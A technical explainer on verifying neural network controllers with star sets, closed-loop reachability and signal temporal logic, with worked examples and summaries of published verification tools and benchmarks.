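# Verifying temporal and probabilistic properties of neural network controllers with star sets

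## What are star sets, closed-loop reachability and signal temporal logic?

A neural network controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. It reads measurements, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, and returns a command, such as a braking force. The system responds, the network reads the new measurements, and the loop repeats many times a second. Engineers usually evaluate a controller by simulating it from many starting states, but good results from those states don't prove that it will behave correctly from the infinitely many others. Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for every starting state in a specified set.

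Reachability analysis is one way to get such a proof. It tracks the reachable set, which contains all the states the system can be in at a given time step, through the network and the physics, rather than simulating a single state. A star set is a data structure for storing reachable sets. It suits questions about time because it links each state to the initial state that led to it. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements, such as "the gap to the car ahead stays safe for the next five seconds" or "the drone reaches the pad within twenty steps". Much of the work applying star sets to neural networks comes from Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues, who built the verification tools NNV and, later, StarV.

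### Star sets

A star set, or star, in n dimensions consists of all points

x = c + Vα, where α satisfies Cα ≤ d.

Here c is a vector of n numbers, the centre, and V is a matrix with n rows and m columns, which are the generators. The vector α holds m unknowns, the predicate variables. The matrix C and the vector d define a set of linear inequalities, the predicate P, which limits the values α may take. A star is written ⟨c, V, P⟩. The values of α that satisfy P form a flat-sided body, which V stretches, turns or flattens and c then shifts. For example, if c = (0, 0), V is the identity matrix and both predicate variables range between −1 and 1, the star is a square of side 2 centred on the origin.

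*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, presents the star as a generalisation of the zonotope, an older representation in which every predicate variable ranges freely over [−1, 1]. A zonotope is therefore symmetric about its centre, but a star need not be, because its predicate variables α may range over any convex polytope. Every bounded convex polyhedron is a star with c = 0, the identity matrix as V, and the polyhedron's own inequalities as the predicate.

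Two operations account for most of the work in a neural network, and both are cheap on stars. The first is the affine map, which sends x to Wx + b. Substituting the definition gives

Wx + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α,

so the result is again a star, with a new centre and new generators, and the predicate does not change at all. The cost is one matrix multiplication. The other operation is intersection with a half-space, the region hᵀx ≤ g on one side of a flat boundary. Substituting again turns the condition into (hᵀV)α ≤ g − hᵀc. This is one more linear inequality on α, so the algorithm appends a row to C and an entry to d and leaves c and V alone. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* *Functions*, prove both facts, along with two that a verifier needs constantly. A star is empty exactly when no α satisfies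 its predicate, and the smallest value of a coordinate xᵢ is cᵢ plus the minimum of Vᵢα over the predicate, where Vᵢ is the i-th row of V. Both are linear programs, a kind of optimisation problem that standard solvers handle quickly.

Affine maps take more computation on plain polyhedra than on star sets. NNV's older polyhedron method converted back and forth between a list of faces and a list of corners, and Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, attribute its poor scaling to those conversions and to slow affine maps. Every layer of a neural network begins with an affine map, so star sets reduce the computation at every layer.

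### One ReLU neuron

After the affine map, each neuron applies an activation function. Papers in this area usually use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. ReLU is affine on each side of zero, though not overall, and the exact algorithm uses this. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm one neuron at a time. For neuron i, the algorithm first finds the lowest value l and the highest value u that xᵢ takes in the star.

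- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active everywhere, and the star stays as it is.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive everywhere, and a matrix M sets coordinate i to zero. M is the identity matrix with a zero in the i-th diagonal place.
- If l < 0 < u, the algorithm splits the star. One half gains the inequality xᵢ ≥ 0 and becomes ⟨c, V, P ∧ xᵢ ≥ 0⟩. The other half gains xᵢ ≤ 0, and M then flattens it to ⟨Mc, MV, P ∧ xᵢ ≤ 0⟩.

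Applying this to the first coordinate of the square leaves the half with α₁ ≥ 0 unchanged as a rectangle and flattens the half with α₁ ≤ 0 onto the vertical axis, giving a line segment from −1 to 1. The exact output is the union of the two. Here the segment is the left edge of the rectangle, so the union is the rectangle itself, but the union may not be convex in other cases. For example, the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) becomes a line with a bend at the origin, which no single star can represent exactly. The algorithm therefore keeps both stars for the remaining steps.

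In the worst case, a network with N neurons therefore produces 2ᴺ stars. Real networks produce far fewer, because most neurons do not change sign over a small input set and most combinations of signs contradict one another. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that give collision-avoidance advice to aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the worst case is 2³⁰⁰ stars. For one of them, Tran and colleagues obtained 421 stars, 60 of which touched a region they had declared unsafe. Because the input and output depend on the same α, they could recover every input that leads to a violation by adding the inequality for "unsafe" to the predicate of each of those 60 stars, then mapping the remaining values of α through the centre and generators of the *input* star. This took under a second.

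When the number of stars grows too large, a second algorithm avoids splitting altogether. For each neuron whose sign is uncertain it introduces a new predicate variable αₘ₊₁, which stands for the neuron's output, and it imposes three inequalities:

αₘ₊₁ ≥ 0, αₘ₊₁ ≥ xᵢ, αₘ₊₁ ≤ u(xᵢ − l)/(u − l).

These three constraints form a triangle in the input-output plane with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU graph is the triangle's two lower edges, and the rest of the triangle is error. Since xᵢ = cᵢ + Vᵢα, all three constraints are linear in the predicate variables, and the third becomes αₘ₊₁ − (u/(u − l))·Vᵢα ≤ u(cᵢ − l)/(u − l). (The pseudocode in the 2019 paper has a different constant on the right, apparently by mistake.) The algorithm then uses M to set coordinate i to zero and appends the i-th unit vector as a new generator, so that the coordinate equals αₘ₊₁.

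The triangle relaxation produces one star per layer, however many neurons are uncertain, but it lengthens the predicate by up to one variable and three inequalities for each neuron in the network. Antal and colleagues note that the triangle is the tightest relaxation that convex linear constraints allow for a single neuron. Zonotope methods use a parallelogram around the same graph, and the abstract-domain method DeepPoly keeps only one of the two lower edges, so both include more unreachable states. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) applies the same relaxation to image classifiers.

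A verifier is sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. It is complete if it also never returns "unknown" and never reports a false violation. The exact method is sound and complete, while the triangle method is only sound. According to NNV's documentation, VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, both methods return "safe" if no output star intersects the unsafe half-space. If one does, the exact method can return "unsafe", but the triangle method must return "unknown" because the overlap may consist entirely of states that never occur.

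The time this takes in practice depends on the network. Tran and colleagues checked 45 networks against an ACAS Xu property about the score of the "clear of conflict" advice. The exact method took 1,371 seconds and found 42 networks safe and three unsafe. The approximate method took 52 seconds, proved 29 safe and left 16 undecided. The 2019 paper reports that the exact method ran about 19 times faster on average than Reluplex, an earlier exact verifier, but the star method was given 90 processor cores. In the one comparison on a single core, the star method took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653.

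Current versions of NNV also offer a looser setting, which *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes as a relaxed star. A parameter controls how far the computed set may exceed the true one, and when it is zero, the relaxed star is the same as the triangle method.

### Closing the loop

In a control system the network's output changes the state, and the new state becomes the network's next input. The physical system, which control engineers call the plant, follows

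xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ

in the simplest case, where xₖ is the state at step k, uₖ is the command, and A and B are fixed matrices. The controller is a ReLU network F with uₖ = F(xₖ). If the network sees only some linear measurements of the state, one more affine map goes in front of it. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, compute the exact reachable set of this loop as follows.

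1. Start with a star of current states, ⟨c, V, P⟩.
2. Send it through the network with exact splits. This yields several stars of commands, ⟨c̃ⱼ, Ṽⱼ, P̃ⱼ⟩, one for each feasible pattern of active and inactive neurons.
3. Observe that each P̃ⱼ contains all the inequalities of P together with those that the splits added. It therefore picks out precisely the part of the state star that leads to the j-th star of commands.
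4. On that part the state is c + Vα and the command is c̃ⱼ + Ṽⱼα, with the same α in both. The next state is then (Ac + Bc̃ⱼ) + (AV + BṼⱼ)α, so the next star is ⟨Ac + Bc̃ⱼ, AV + BṼⱼ, P̃ⱼ⟩.
5. Repeat from step 1 for every star so obtained.

A system with one state variable shows why the shared α in step 4 matters. The plant is x⁺ = x + u, where x⁺ is the next state, and the controller is u = −2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), a network with two hidden neurons. The initial state is x₀ = α with α in [−1, 1], so the initial set is a star with centre 0 and generator 1.

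The splits give two patterns. For α ≥ 0, the first neuron is active and outputs α, and the second outputs 0. For α ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs −α. The command is −2α in both cases, so the generator of the next star is 1 + (−2) = −1, and x₁ = −α. The controller flips the sign of the state, so the reachable set at step 1 is [−1, 1], the same as at the start.

Suppose a method stores the states as the interval [−1, 1] and the commands as the interval [−2, 2], but does not record which command belongs to which state. It has to allow for every pairing, including state 1 with command 2, so it computes [−3, 3] for the next states and [−9, 9] for the step after that. The interval triples in width at every step, while the real system never leaves [−1, 1].

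Tran and colleagues found the same effect in an emergency braking system. The state was the car's speed and its distance to an obstacle. The braking controller had hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU neurons and was trained by reinforcement learning in a driving simulator. A second network converted the braking force and the speed into an acceleration, so the analysis had to combine the first network's output with the speed that had produced it. For initial distances of 97 to 97.5 metres and initial speeds of 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second, the reachable sets computed with polyhedra and with intervals became too coarse to use after two time steps, while the exact star sets stayed tight for all 50.

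Repeating the loop makes a tree of stars, and a branch is one path through that tree: one combination of active and inactive neurons over the whole run, together with the values of α that produce it. Along a branch the predicate only ever gains inequalities. Impose the final predicate on all the earlier stars too, and the outcome is a sequence

⟨c₀, V₀, P⟩, ⟨c₁, V₁, P⟩, …, ⟨c_K, V_K, P⟩

in which only the centres and generators differ. This is a trace of stars. Choose any α that satisfies P, and c₀ + V₀α, c₁ + V₁α and so on are the successive states of one actual run of the system. A trace of stars is thus a bundle of complete trajectories, with α as the label of each. The label can also carry a probability distribution, as it does in the later tool that Tran, Choi and colleagues, in *StarV*, present.

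How much approximation weakens this link depends on the method. The triangle method keeps the old predicate variables and adds new ones (earlier stars in the trace get columns of zeros for the new variables), but α alone no longer determines the run. In the one-variable system, both neurons have inputs between −1 and 1. From the start α = 0, the true next state is 0, but the two triangles allow each neuron to output anything from 0 to 0.5, and so allow any next state between −1 and 1. The interval at step 1 is still exact, but the connection between a starting state and its successor is looser.

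The approximate scheme in the braking study computes the commands exactly, encloses all the resulting states in one box, and starts the next step from that box with fresh predicate variables. A point in the box at step 10 therefore cannot be traced back to a point in the starting set. The scheme still bounded the states very well, with almost no error for the first 45 steps, and it computed 50 steps in 104 seconds, against 831 for the exact method.

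### The reach-avoid question

These methods were first used to show that a system avoids unsafe states. *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* defines the general problem as deciding, given a model, a set of starting states and an unsafe set, whether the system can get from some starting state to an unsafe state in finitely many steps. An analyser returns either a proof that it cannot or a run that does. For a bounded number of steps K, safety means that the reachable set Xₖ does not intersect the unsafe set at any step k from 0 to K. If the reachable sets are represented by stars and the unsafe set is a half-space, checking this requires solving one linear feasibility problem per star.

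Adding a goal region turns this into the reach-avoid question of whether the system, from every start, stays out of the unsafe set and reaches the goal by step K. To show that it reaches the goal, it is sufficient that some Xₖ lies entirely inside the goal, which can be checked by maximising the goal's inequalities over each star. Reach-avoid analysis is not limited to stars. *Verification in the Loop* (2021) uses reachable sets to train controllers with reach-avoid guarantees, and approximates the network by polynomials with an error bound.

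In an adaptive cruise control example that Tran and colleagues verified with NNV, a car follows another in the same lane, and the driver in front suddenly brakes. The controller has five layers of 20 ReLU neurons and acts every 0.1 seconds. For the next five seconds, or 50 steps, the gap between the cars, D_rel, must stay at or above 10 + 1.4·v_ego, where v_ego is the speed of the following car. If the lead car starts at 29 to 30 metres per second, the system is safe, and the proof took under ten seconds. If it starts below 27, the system is unsafe. These results are for a linear model of the two cars. When the team added a small friction term, which made the model nonlinear, all the cases they tried were unsafe. The network had learned to control the linear model, and the safety proof applies only to that model.

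### Signal temporal logic

"Never enter this region" and "end up in that one" are simple requirements, but engineers often want to specify more about order and timing. The specification in the braking study already had the form of a temporal formula, requiring the time to collision to exceed the time for a full stop *until* the last step. Since the last step always comes, the team could check this as a safety condition at each step, but other formulas are harder to reduce in this way.

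STL began, as *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) recounts, as an extension of Metric Interval Temporal Logic to real-valued signals in continuous time. For a sampled system a signal is just a sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and intervals count time steps, a convention that *STLCG++* (2025) also follows. The grammar is short. In the form that *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (2023) uses, a formula φ is one of

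μ(x) ≥ 0, ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ, φ U_[a,b] ψ.

The predicate μ(x) ≥ 0 compares a function of the current state with zero. For "speed at most 30", μ(x) = 30 − speed. The symbols ¬, ∧ and U mean "not", "and" and "until", and the other operators are abbreviations built from them. "Or", φ ∨ ψ, is short for ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ). "Eventually φ", F_[a,b] φ, is short for true U_[a,b] φ, and "always φ", G_[a,b] φ, is short for ¬F_[a,b] ¬φ. A formula is bounded if all its intervals are finite, in which case its truth depends on finitely many steps. For example, G_[0,40] F_[0,10] φ depends on steps 0 to 50.

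STL has two sets of rules. One returns true or false, and the other returns a number, the robustness ρ, which measures the margin.

| Formula | True at step t if | Robustness at step t |
|---|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | μ(xₜ) ≥ 0 | μ(xₜ) |
| ¬φ | φ is false at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | both are true at t | min of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one is true at t | max of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G_[a,b] φ | φ is true at every step from t+a to t+b | min of ρ(φ, t′) over those steps |
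| F_[a,b] φ | φ is true at some step from t+a to t+b | max of ρ(φ, t′) over those steps |
| φ U_[a,b] ψ | ψ is true at some step t′ from t+a to t+b, and φ at every step from t to t′ | max over t′ of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the min of ρ(φ, s) for s from t to t′ |

Robustness replaces "for all" with a minimum and "there exists" with a maximum. A requirement that must hold at every step is therefore scored by its worst step, and one that must hold at least once is scored by its best. The rule for "until" varies slightly between works. The table follows *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), where φ must still hold at the step t′ when ψ becomes true. *RTAMT* (2020), which describes a monitoring tool, requires φ only at the steps strictly between t and t′. The two definitions can give different results for the same signal, so it is worth checking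 which one a tool uses before relying on its result for an "until" formula.

For the cruise controller, with 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, the safety requirement and its robustness take two lines:

φ = G_[0,50] (D_rel − 10 − 1.4·v_ego ≥ 0)
ρ(φ, 0) = the minimum over k = 0, …, 50 of D_rel(k) − 10 − 1.4·v_ego(k)

The robustness is measured in metres. In NNV's scenario, the cars start 59 to 62 metres apart and the following car drives at 30 to 30.5 metres per second, so the margin at step 0 is between 6.3 and 10 metres. The robustness of the whole run can be no larger than that, and it is negative if the gap is too short at any step. If short lapses are tolerable as long as the safe gap returns within a second, the formula becomes G_[0,40] F_[0,10] (D_rel − 10 − 1.4·v_ego ≥ 0), and its robustness is a minimum of maxima. This formula concerns the order of events within one run, so checking the reachable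 set separately at each step does not in general decide it.

The two sets of rules agree wherever the robustness is not zero. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states as a theorem that a signal satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. A robustness of exactly zero does not by itself determine whether the signal satisfies the formula. *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* counts zero as true, but negation maps zero to zero, so applying that convention to φ and ¬φ separately makes both true. The robustness is a margin in the units of whichever predicate decides the minimum or maximum. A formula that combines a distance with a speed therefore compares metres with metres per second, and rescaling one predicate can change the robustness without changing whether the signal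 satisfies the formula.

The sign-flipping system's states at steps 0 and 1 are x₀ = α and x₁ = −α, with α in [−1, 1]. One specification for it is "eventually within steps 0 to 1, x ≥ 0.5", written F_[0,1] (x − 0.5 ≥ 0). From α = 0.8 the run is 0.8, −0.8, so the robustness is the larger of 0.3 and −1.3, and the formula holds with a margin of 0.3. From α = 0.2 the run is 0.2, −0.2, so the robustness is the larger of −0.3 and −0.7, which is −0.3, and the formula fails.

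## Can a temporal formula be decided from reachable sets alone?

The sign-flipping system satisfies "eventually x ≥ 0.5" from α = 0.8 and violates it from α = 0.2. Testing starting values one at a time never covers the whole interval [−1, 1], so a proof has to use the stars. Checking each predicate on each reachable set and combining the results according to the formula gives reliable positive verdicts, but it cannot prove some formulas that every trajectory satisfies. This is because a sequence of sets does not record which state at one step leads to which state at the next. Stars keep this information through their shared predicate variables, and for linear plants with ReLU controllers that is enough to decide the formula exactly.

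### Checking one set at a time

A predicate such as x ≥ 0 is true or false at a single state, but a set may contain some states that satisfy it and others that do not. The predicate's value on such a set is "unknown". For a star ⟨c, V, P⟩ and a predicate aᵀx ≥ b, two linear programs determine the value by computing the minimum and maximum of aᵀc + aᵀVα over all α that satisfy P. The predicate is true on the star if the minimum is at least b, false if the maximum is below b, and unknown otherwise.

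In *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic*, Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2025) write "unknown" as the interval [0, 1], since the truth value could be 0 or 1, and define "and", "or" and "not" by trying each possible value. "False and unknown" is false and "true or unknown" is true, but "true and unknown" and "false or unknown" are both unknown. "Always" joins the steps in its interval with "and", and "eventually" joins them with "or". "φ until ψ" is true if ψ is true on the whole reachable set at some step and φ is true on every set up to then.

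*Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Lercher and Althoff, 2024) obtains such values from ordinary two-valued logic. It evaluates the formula once with every "unknown" replaced by false and once with every "unknown" replaced by true. If the two results agree, that result is the verdict. Otherwise, the verdict is unknown. This works because changing an input of "and", "or" or "until" from false to true cannot change the output from true to false. The two evaluations therefore give lower and upper bounds on the result for every way of filling in the unknowns. Negation reverses the order, so the two bounds swap.

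One of their examples is a system whose state x starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and grows at a rate between 0.9 and 1.1 per second. The formula is "x exceeds 1 at some time in the next five seconds". After t seconds the lowest reachable state is −0.5 + 0.9t, which passes 1 at about 1.67 seconds. From then on the whole set satisfies the predicate, so the algorithm can return "true" once it has computed the first 1.8 seconds.

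A verdict of "true" means that every trajectory satisfies the formula, and "false" means that every trajectory violates it, so one violating trajectory is not enough for "false". The sign-flipping system violates "eventually x ≥ 0.5" from α = 0.2 but satisfies it from α = 0.8, so checking its reachable sets can only return "unknown".

### A true formula that the sets cannot prove

The weaker formula "eventually within steps 0 to 1, x ≥ 0", or F_[0,1] (x ≥ 0), holds on every trajectory, because the trajectory from α is α, −α, and at least one of these two numbers is non-negative. But the reachable set is [−1, 1] at both steps, so the predicate is unknown at each, and "unknown or unknown" is unknown. Computing the sets more accurately cannot help, because they are already exact.

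No procedure can decide the formula from these two sets alone, because the same sets belong to one system that satisfies it and another that doesn't. A system that keeps its state, so that x₀ = α and x₁ = α, also has reachable sets [−1, 1] and [−1, 1], yet it violates the formula for every negative α.

The set-by-set check requires a single step at which all trajectories satisfy x ≥ 0, whereas the formula allows each trajectory to satisfy it at a different step. For the same reason, an inference in Lercher and Althoff's soundness proof holds in only one direction. If all trajectories satisfy ψ at the same time, then each trajectory satisfies ψ at some time, but the converse does not follow.

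Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016), in *STL Model Checking of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, describe the same problem in terms of extra trajectories. A sequence of sets contains every trajectory that stays inside it, including ones the system cannot follow. For example, the trajectory −1, −1 lies inside [−1, 1] at both steps and violates the formula, although the real system moves from −1 to 1.

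Splitting the starting set can repair some of these failures. In the sign-flipping system, the ReLU splits already separate α ≥ 0 from α ≤ 0. On the first branch x₀ ≥ 0 everywhere, and on the second x₁ ≥ 0 everywhere, so checking the branches separately proves the formula. This works only because the network splits where the predicate changes sign. Every trajectory also satisfies "x₀ ≥ 1/3 or x₁ ≥ −1/3", meaning α ≥ 1/3 or α ≤ 1/3. But on the branch with α ≥ 0, x₀ ranges over [0, 1] and x₁ over [−1, 0], so both predicates are unknown. Repeatedly halving the branch never puts a boundary at exactly 1/3, so one piece always stays undecided. When the two satisfying regions overlap, a fine enough partition works, though the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of predicate variables.

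The failure also occurs in realistic tasks. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) gives the example of a mobile robot that must visit a region S₁ during the first four seconds, be in S₂ exactly six seconds after that visit, and avoid S₃ throughout. The robot always succeeds, but its reachable set is never entirely inside S₁, so the set-based method of Roehm and colleagues reports a violation no matter how accurate the sets are.

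### Deciding the formula over the shared variables

In the sign-flipping system, both stars use the same α. The trajectory from α satisfies the predicate at step 0 if α ≥ 0 and at step 1 if −α ≥ 0. The formula's satisfaction set is therefore {α ≥ 0} ∪ {−α ≥ 0}, which is all of [−1, 1], so the formula holds.

The same idea works for any bounded formula φ whose predicates are linear inequalities. A trace along one branch is a sequence of stars ⟨c₀, V₀, P⟩, …, ⟨c_K, V_K, P⟩.

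1. Replace the temporal operators by "and" and "or" over the finitely many steps they refer to.
2. Negate the formula, and move the negation inwards until it applies only to predicates. Then rearrange the result into disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives joined by "or", each of which is a conjunction of inequalities.
3. Substitute xₖ = cₖ + Vₖα. The violated predicate aᵀxₖ < b becomes aᵀVₖα < b − aᵀcₖ, a linear inequality on α.
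4. For each conjunction, add the inequalities of P and use linear programming to test whether any α satisfies them all.
5. Repeat for every branch. If no conjunction is feasible on any branch, φ holds from every starting state. If one is feasible, its α gives a starting state c₀ + V₀α whose trajectory violates φ.

Negating a predicate with ≥ produces a strict inequality, which linear programming does not handle directly. One solution is to replace each aᵀxₖ < b with aᵀxₖ ≤ b − ε, where ε is a slack variable, and maximise ε. The conjunction is feasible exactly when the maximum is positive. For F_[0,1] (x ≥ 0) the negation is x₀ < 0 and x₁ < 0, so the constraints are α ≤ −ε and −α ≤ −ε. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2ε, so ε cannot be positive, which proves the formula. Without the slack, replacing < with ≤ would return α = 0 as a violation, although x = 0 satisfies the predicate.

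For "eventually x ≥ 0.5", the constraints are α ≤ 0.5 − ε and −α ≤ 0.5 − ε. The maximum ε is 0.5, at α = 0, so the formula fails, and the trajectory 0, 0 violates it by the widest margin. The largest ε over all conjunctions and branches is the negative of the lowest robustness of φ. Encoding the formula as a neural network can also bound this robustness.

The number of linear programs depends on the formula. The cruise controller is required to always restore the safe gap within a second. It violates this requirement if, for some step k from 0 to 40, the gap is too short at every step from k to k + 10. The negated requirement is therefore already in disjunctive normal form, with 41 conjunctions of 11 inequalities each, so each branch needs 41 linear programs. Other formulas can have much larger normal forms.

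Kochdumper and Bak implemented a closely related procedure for linear systems without neural networks. They use zonotopes rather than stars, and call the shared variables factors. The vector of factors describes the initial state and the uncertain input during each time step, so one vector identifies one complete run. For each way in which the formula could fail, their algorithm starts with the set of all factor vectors and intersects it with the polytopes of vectors that produce the necessary violations. It discards a polytope once it becomes empty, and the system is safe if none are left at the end.

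The computed sets have a small error because the system runs in continuous time and its inputs can vary within a step. Some generators of each zonotope represent this error rather than the initial state or the inputs. To account for them, the algorithm widens each unsafe polytope by the largest amount they could contribute. A factor vector in the widened polytope might not produce a real violation, so disproving a formula takes a separate computation. The algorithm runs the same check on ¬φ, which yields polytopes that contain every run satisfying φ. It then looks for a factor vector outside all of them, whose run would therefore violate φ. A vector is outside a polytope if it violates the constraint for at least one face. A mixed-integer program, which combines continuous variables with yes-or-no choices, selects which face to use for each polytope. If the algorithm finds neither a proof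 nor a violation, it halves the time step and starts again.

Kochdumper and Bak tested six benchmark systems with 48 to 1,000 state variables, each with one formula that holds and one that narrowly fails. Their verifier decided all twelve formulas correctly, taking between 5 and 60 seconds each, while the method of Roehm and colleagues classified all twelve as unsafe. In the largest system, the formula that holds requires variable x₁₅₁ to stay above 0.07 from time 3 to time 4, or to fall below 0.07 at some time between 4 and 6. Neither half holds for all trajectories, but every trajectory that violates the first half satisfies the second, and the shared factors let the verifier prove this. The verifier also proved the robot's task in 2.89 seconds.

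They prove that the algorithm stops with a correct answer unless the reachable set lies exactly on the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula. They expect this to be rare. The formula F_[0,1] (x ≥ 0) on the sign-flipping system gives an example of such a case. At α = 0 the robustness is zero, so any error in the computed sets would make x₀ < 0 and x₁ < 0 appear possible together. The star procedure avoids the problem in this example because its sets are exact.

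### Exact and over-approximate traces

For a neural network control system, the star procedure is sound and complete under fairly strict conditions. The plant must be linear and discrete-time, the network must be piecewise linear with exact splits, and the set of starting states must be a star. The formula must be bounded, with linear predicates, and the branches must together cover all starting states. Linear programming solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so in practice a computed ε very close to zero is inconclusive.

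The linear programs are the same for an over-approximate trace, but some of their results support weaker conclusions, because the trace contains every real trajectory and also others that the system cannot follow.

| Result of the linear programs | Exact traces | Over-approximate traces |
|---|---|---|
| No conjunction of ¬φ is feasible | φ holds from every start | φ holds from every start |
| Some conjunction of ¬φ is feasible | φ fails from the start c₀ + V₀α | Unknown, unless a simulation confirms the violation |
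| No conjunction of φ is feasible | φ fails from every start | φ fails from every start |

The triangle relaxation gives an example of the middle row. In the sign-flipping system, it replaces the outputs of the two neurons with new predicate variables y₁ and y₂, so the next state is x₁ = α − 2y₁ + 2y₂. From α = −0.2, the first triangle allows y₁ between 0 and 0.4, and the second allows y₂ between 0.2 and 0.6. Choosing y₁ = 0.4 and y₂ = 0.2 gives x₁ = −0.6. Since x₀ and x₁ are then both negative, the linear program finds a possible violation of F_[0,1] (x ≥ 0). The real neurons output 0 and 0.2, which makes the next state 0.2, so the formula holds on this trajectory. Simulating the system from −0.2 shows that the violation is spurious but does not prove the formula for the whole initial set. Proving it requires splitting the neurons exactly or starting from smaller sets.

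### Losing the shared variables in a nonlinear plant

The substitution xₖ = cₖ + Vₖα requires every star in the trace to use the same predicate variables. A linear plant preserves them, but a nonlinear plant generally turns a star into a curved set that a star cannot represent exactly.

The 2020 version of NNV, by Tran and colleagues, offers exact analysis only for linear plants in discrete time. For nonlinear plants, it uses stars for the network and passes the plant to CORA, a reachability toolbox that works with zonotopes. A zonotope cannot store the inequalities that the ReLU splits added to P, so converting a star to a zonotope requires enclosing it in a larger set with its own variables. If the next star starts from that enclosure, the analysis loses the link to the starting states, as it did with the boxes in the braking study.

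Suppose an analysis re-encloses the second set of the sign-flipping system in this way. Then x₀ = α and x₁ = β, where α and β vary independently over [−1, 1]. The negated formula requires α < 0 and β < 0, which α = β = −1 satisfies, so the linear program is feasible and the analysis reports a violation. Each set is still exact, but the analysis can no longer prove the formula.

The loss can be avoided even for nonlinear systems, using what Kochdumper and Bak call dependency-preserving reachability algorithms. The sets these algorithms compute also provide a function that approximates the state reached from each initial state and input, with a guaranteed error bound. However, tight enclosures of curved sets require representations such as polynomial zonotopes or Taylor models, in which states depend on the factors through polynomials. The unsafe regions are then no longer polytopes, so testing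 whether one is empty takes more than a linear program, and finding a violation becomes a mixed-integer polynomial problem. Systems that switch between different dynamics are harder still, because a switch is usually handled by intersecting the reachable set with the region where the switch occurs, and preserving the dependencies through that intersection is difficult.

### Methods that need only the sets

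Methods that use only the reachable sets can still prove many formulas when an analysis has lost the shared variables or a tool never had them. Roehm and colleagues introduced reachset temporal logic (RTL) for this purpose. Its basic statement, Aρ, means that every state in the current reachable set satisfies ρ, where ρ may combine several predicates. Their algorithm rewrites an STL formula as a set of such statements at particular times, joined by "and" and "or". It checks each statement by testing whether the reachable set at that time lies inside a union of polytopes.

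RTL is more precise than three-valued evaluation because it combines predicates that refer to the same time before it checks them. On the set [−1, 1], the formula "x ≥ 0 or x < 0" is unknown in three-valued logic because both of its predicates are unknown. RTL checks A(x ≥ 0 ∨ x < 0), which is true. Roehm and colleagues prove that the translation is sound and complete for formulas whose timing matches the time steps of the sets, but completeness is relative to the sets. If the RTL formula fails, some trajectory inside the sets violates the STL formula, though the system may be unable to follow that trajectory.

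Checking the formula adds little time once the reachable sets have been computed. In one example, an automated car crossing a junction had to keep its speed at or above 10 until it had travelled a distance of 10, which it had to do within two seconds. Computing the reachable sets took 3.8 seconds, and checking the formula took another 0.15 seconds.

Lercher and Althoff's main addition is a fourth truth value, "inconclusive", for times at which the algorithm has not yet computed the reachable set. "Unknown" means that the set contains both satisfying and violating states, and computing reachable sets further ahead will not change that. This distinction lets the verifier run alongside the reachability analysis and stop as soon as the result is settled. In a motion-planning example, a car had to avoid other vehicles for four seconds and, starting within that time, spend at least one second in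 the right-hand lane. The verifier rejected the plan to stay in the middle lane after computing one second of reachable sets, and computed four seconds before accepting the plan to change lanes.

Their tests on a bouncing ball show why "unknown" should not count as "false". One formula required the ball to start falling within 0.1 seconds and to keep falling until, within another second, it was less than 0.01 above the ground. The ball does this, but with a time step of 0.01 seconds the sets were too coarse to prove it. The four-valued method returned "unknown", while the method of Roehm and colleagues returned "false". Lercher and Althoff proved the formula by reducing the step to 0.002 seconds.

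Coarse reachable sets also limited Lercher and Althoff on a nine-variable model of a genetic oscillator. *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) had verified a formula about this model with an earlier three-valued method. Lercher and Althoff got "unknown" for the same formula and could verify it only after relaxing one constant from 0.032 to 0.04.

An "unknown" verdict may come from only a few reachable sets, so refining all of them wastes effort. Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto attach a marker to each unknown value in *Confidence-Based Signal Temporal Logic and Application to Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (European Control Conference talk, 2026). The marker records which reachable set caused the unknown value, and whether this happened because the set crosses a predicate's boundary or because a computation stopped too early. The markers pass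 up through the formula with the truth values, so the algorithm can recompute only the sets that affect the final verdict. In their tests, this was seven times faster than refining without markers using the same reachability software.

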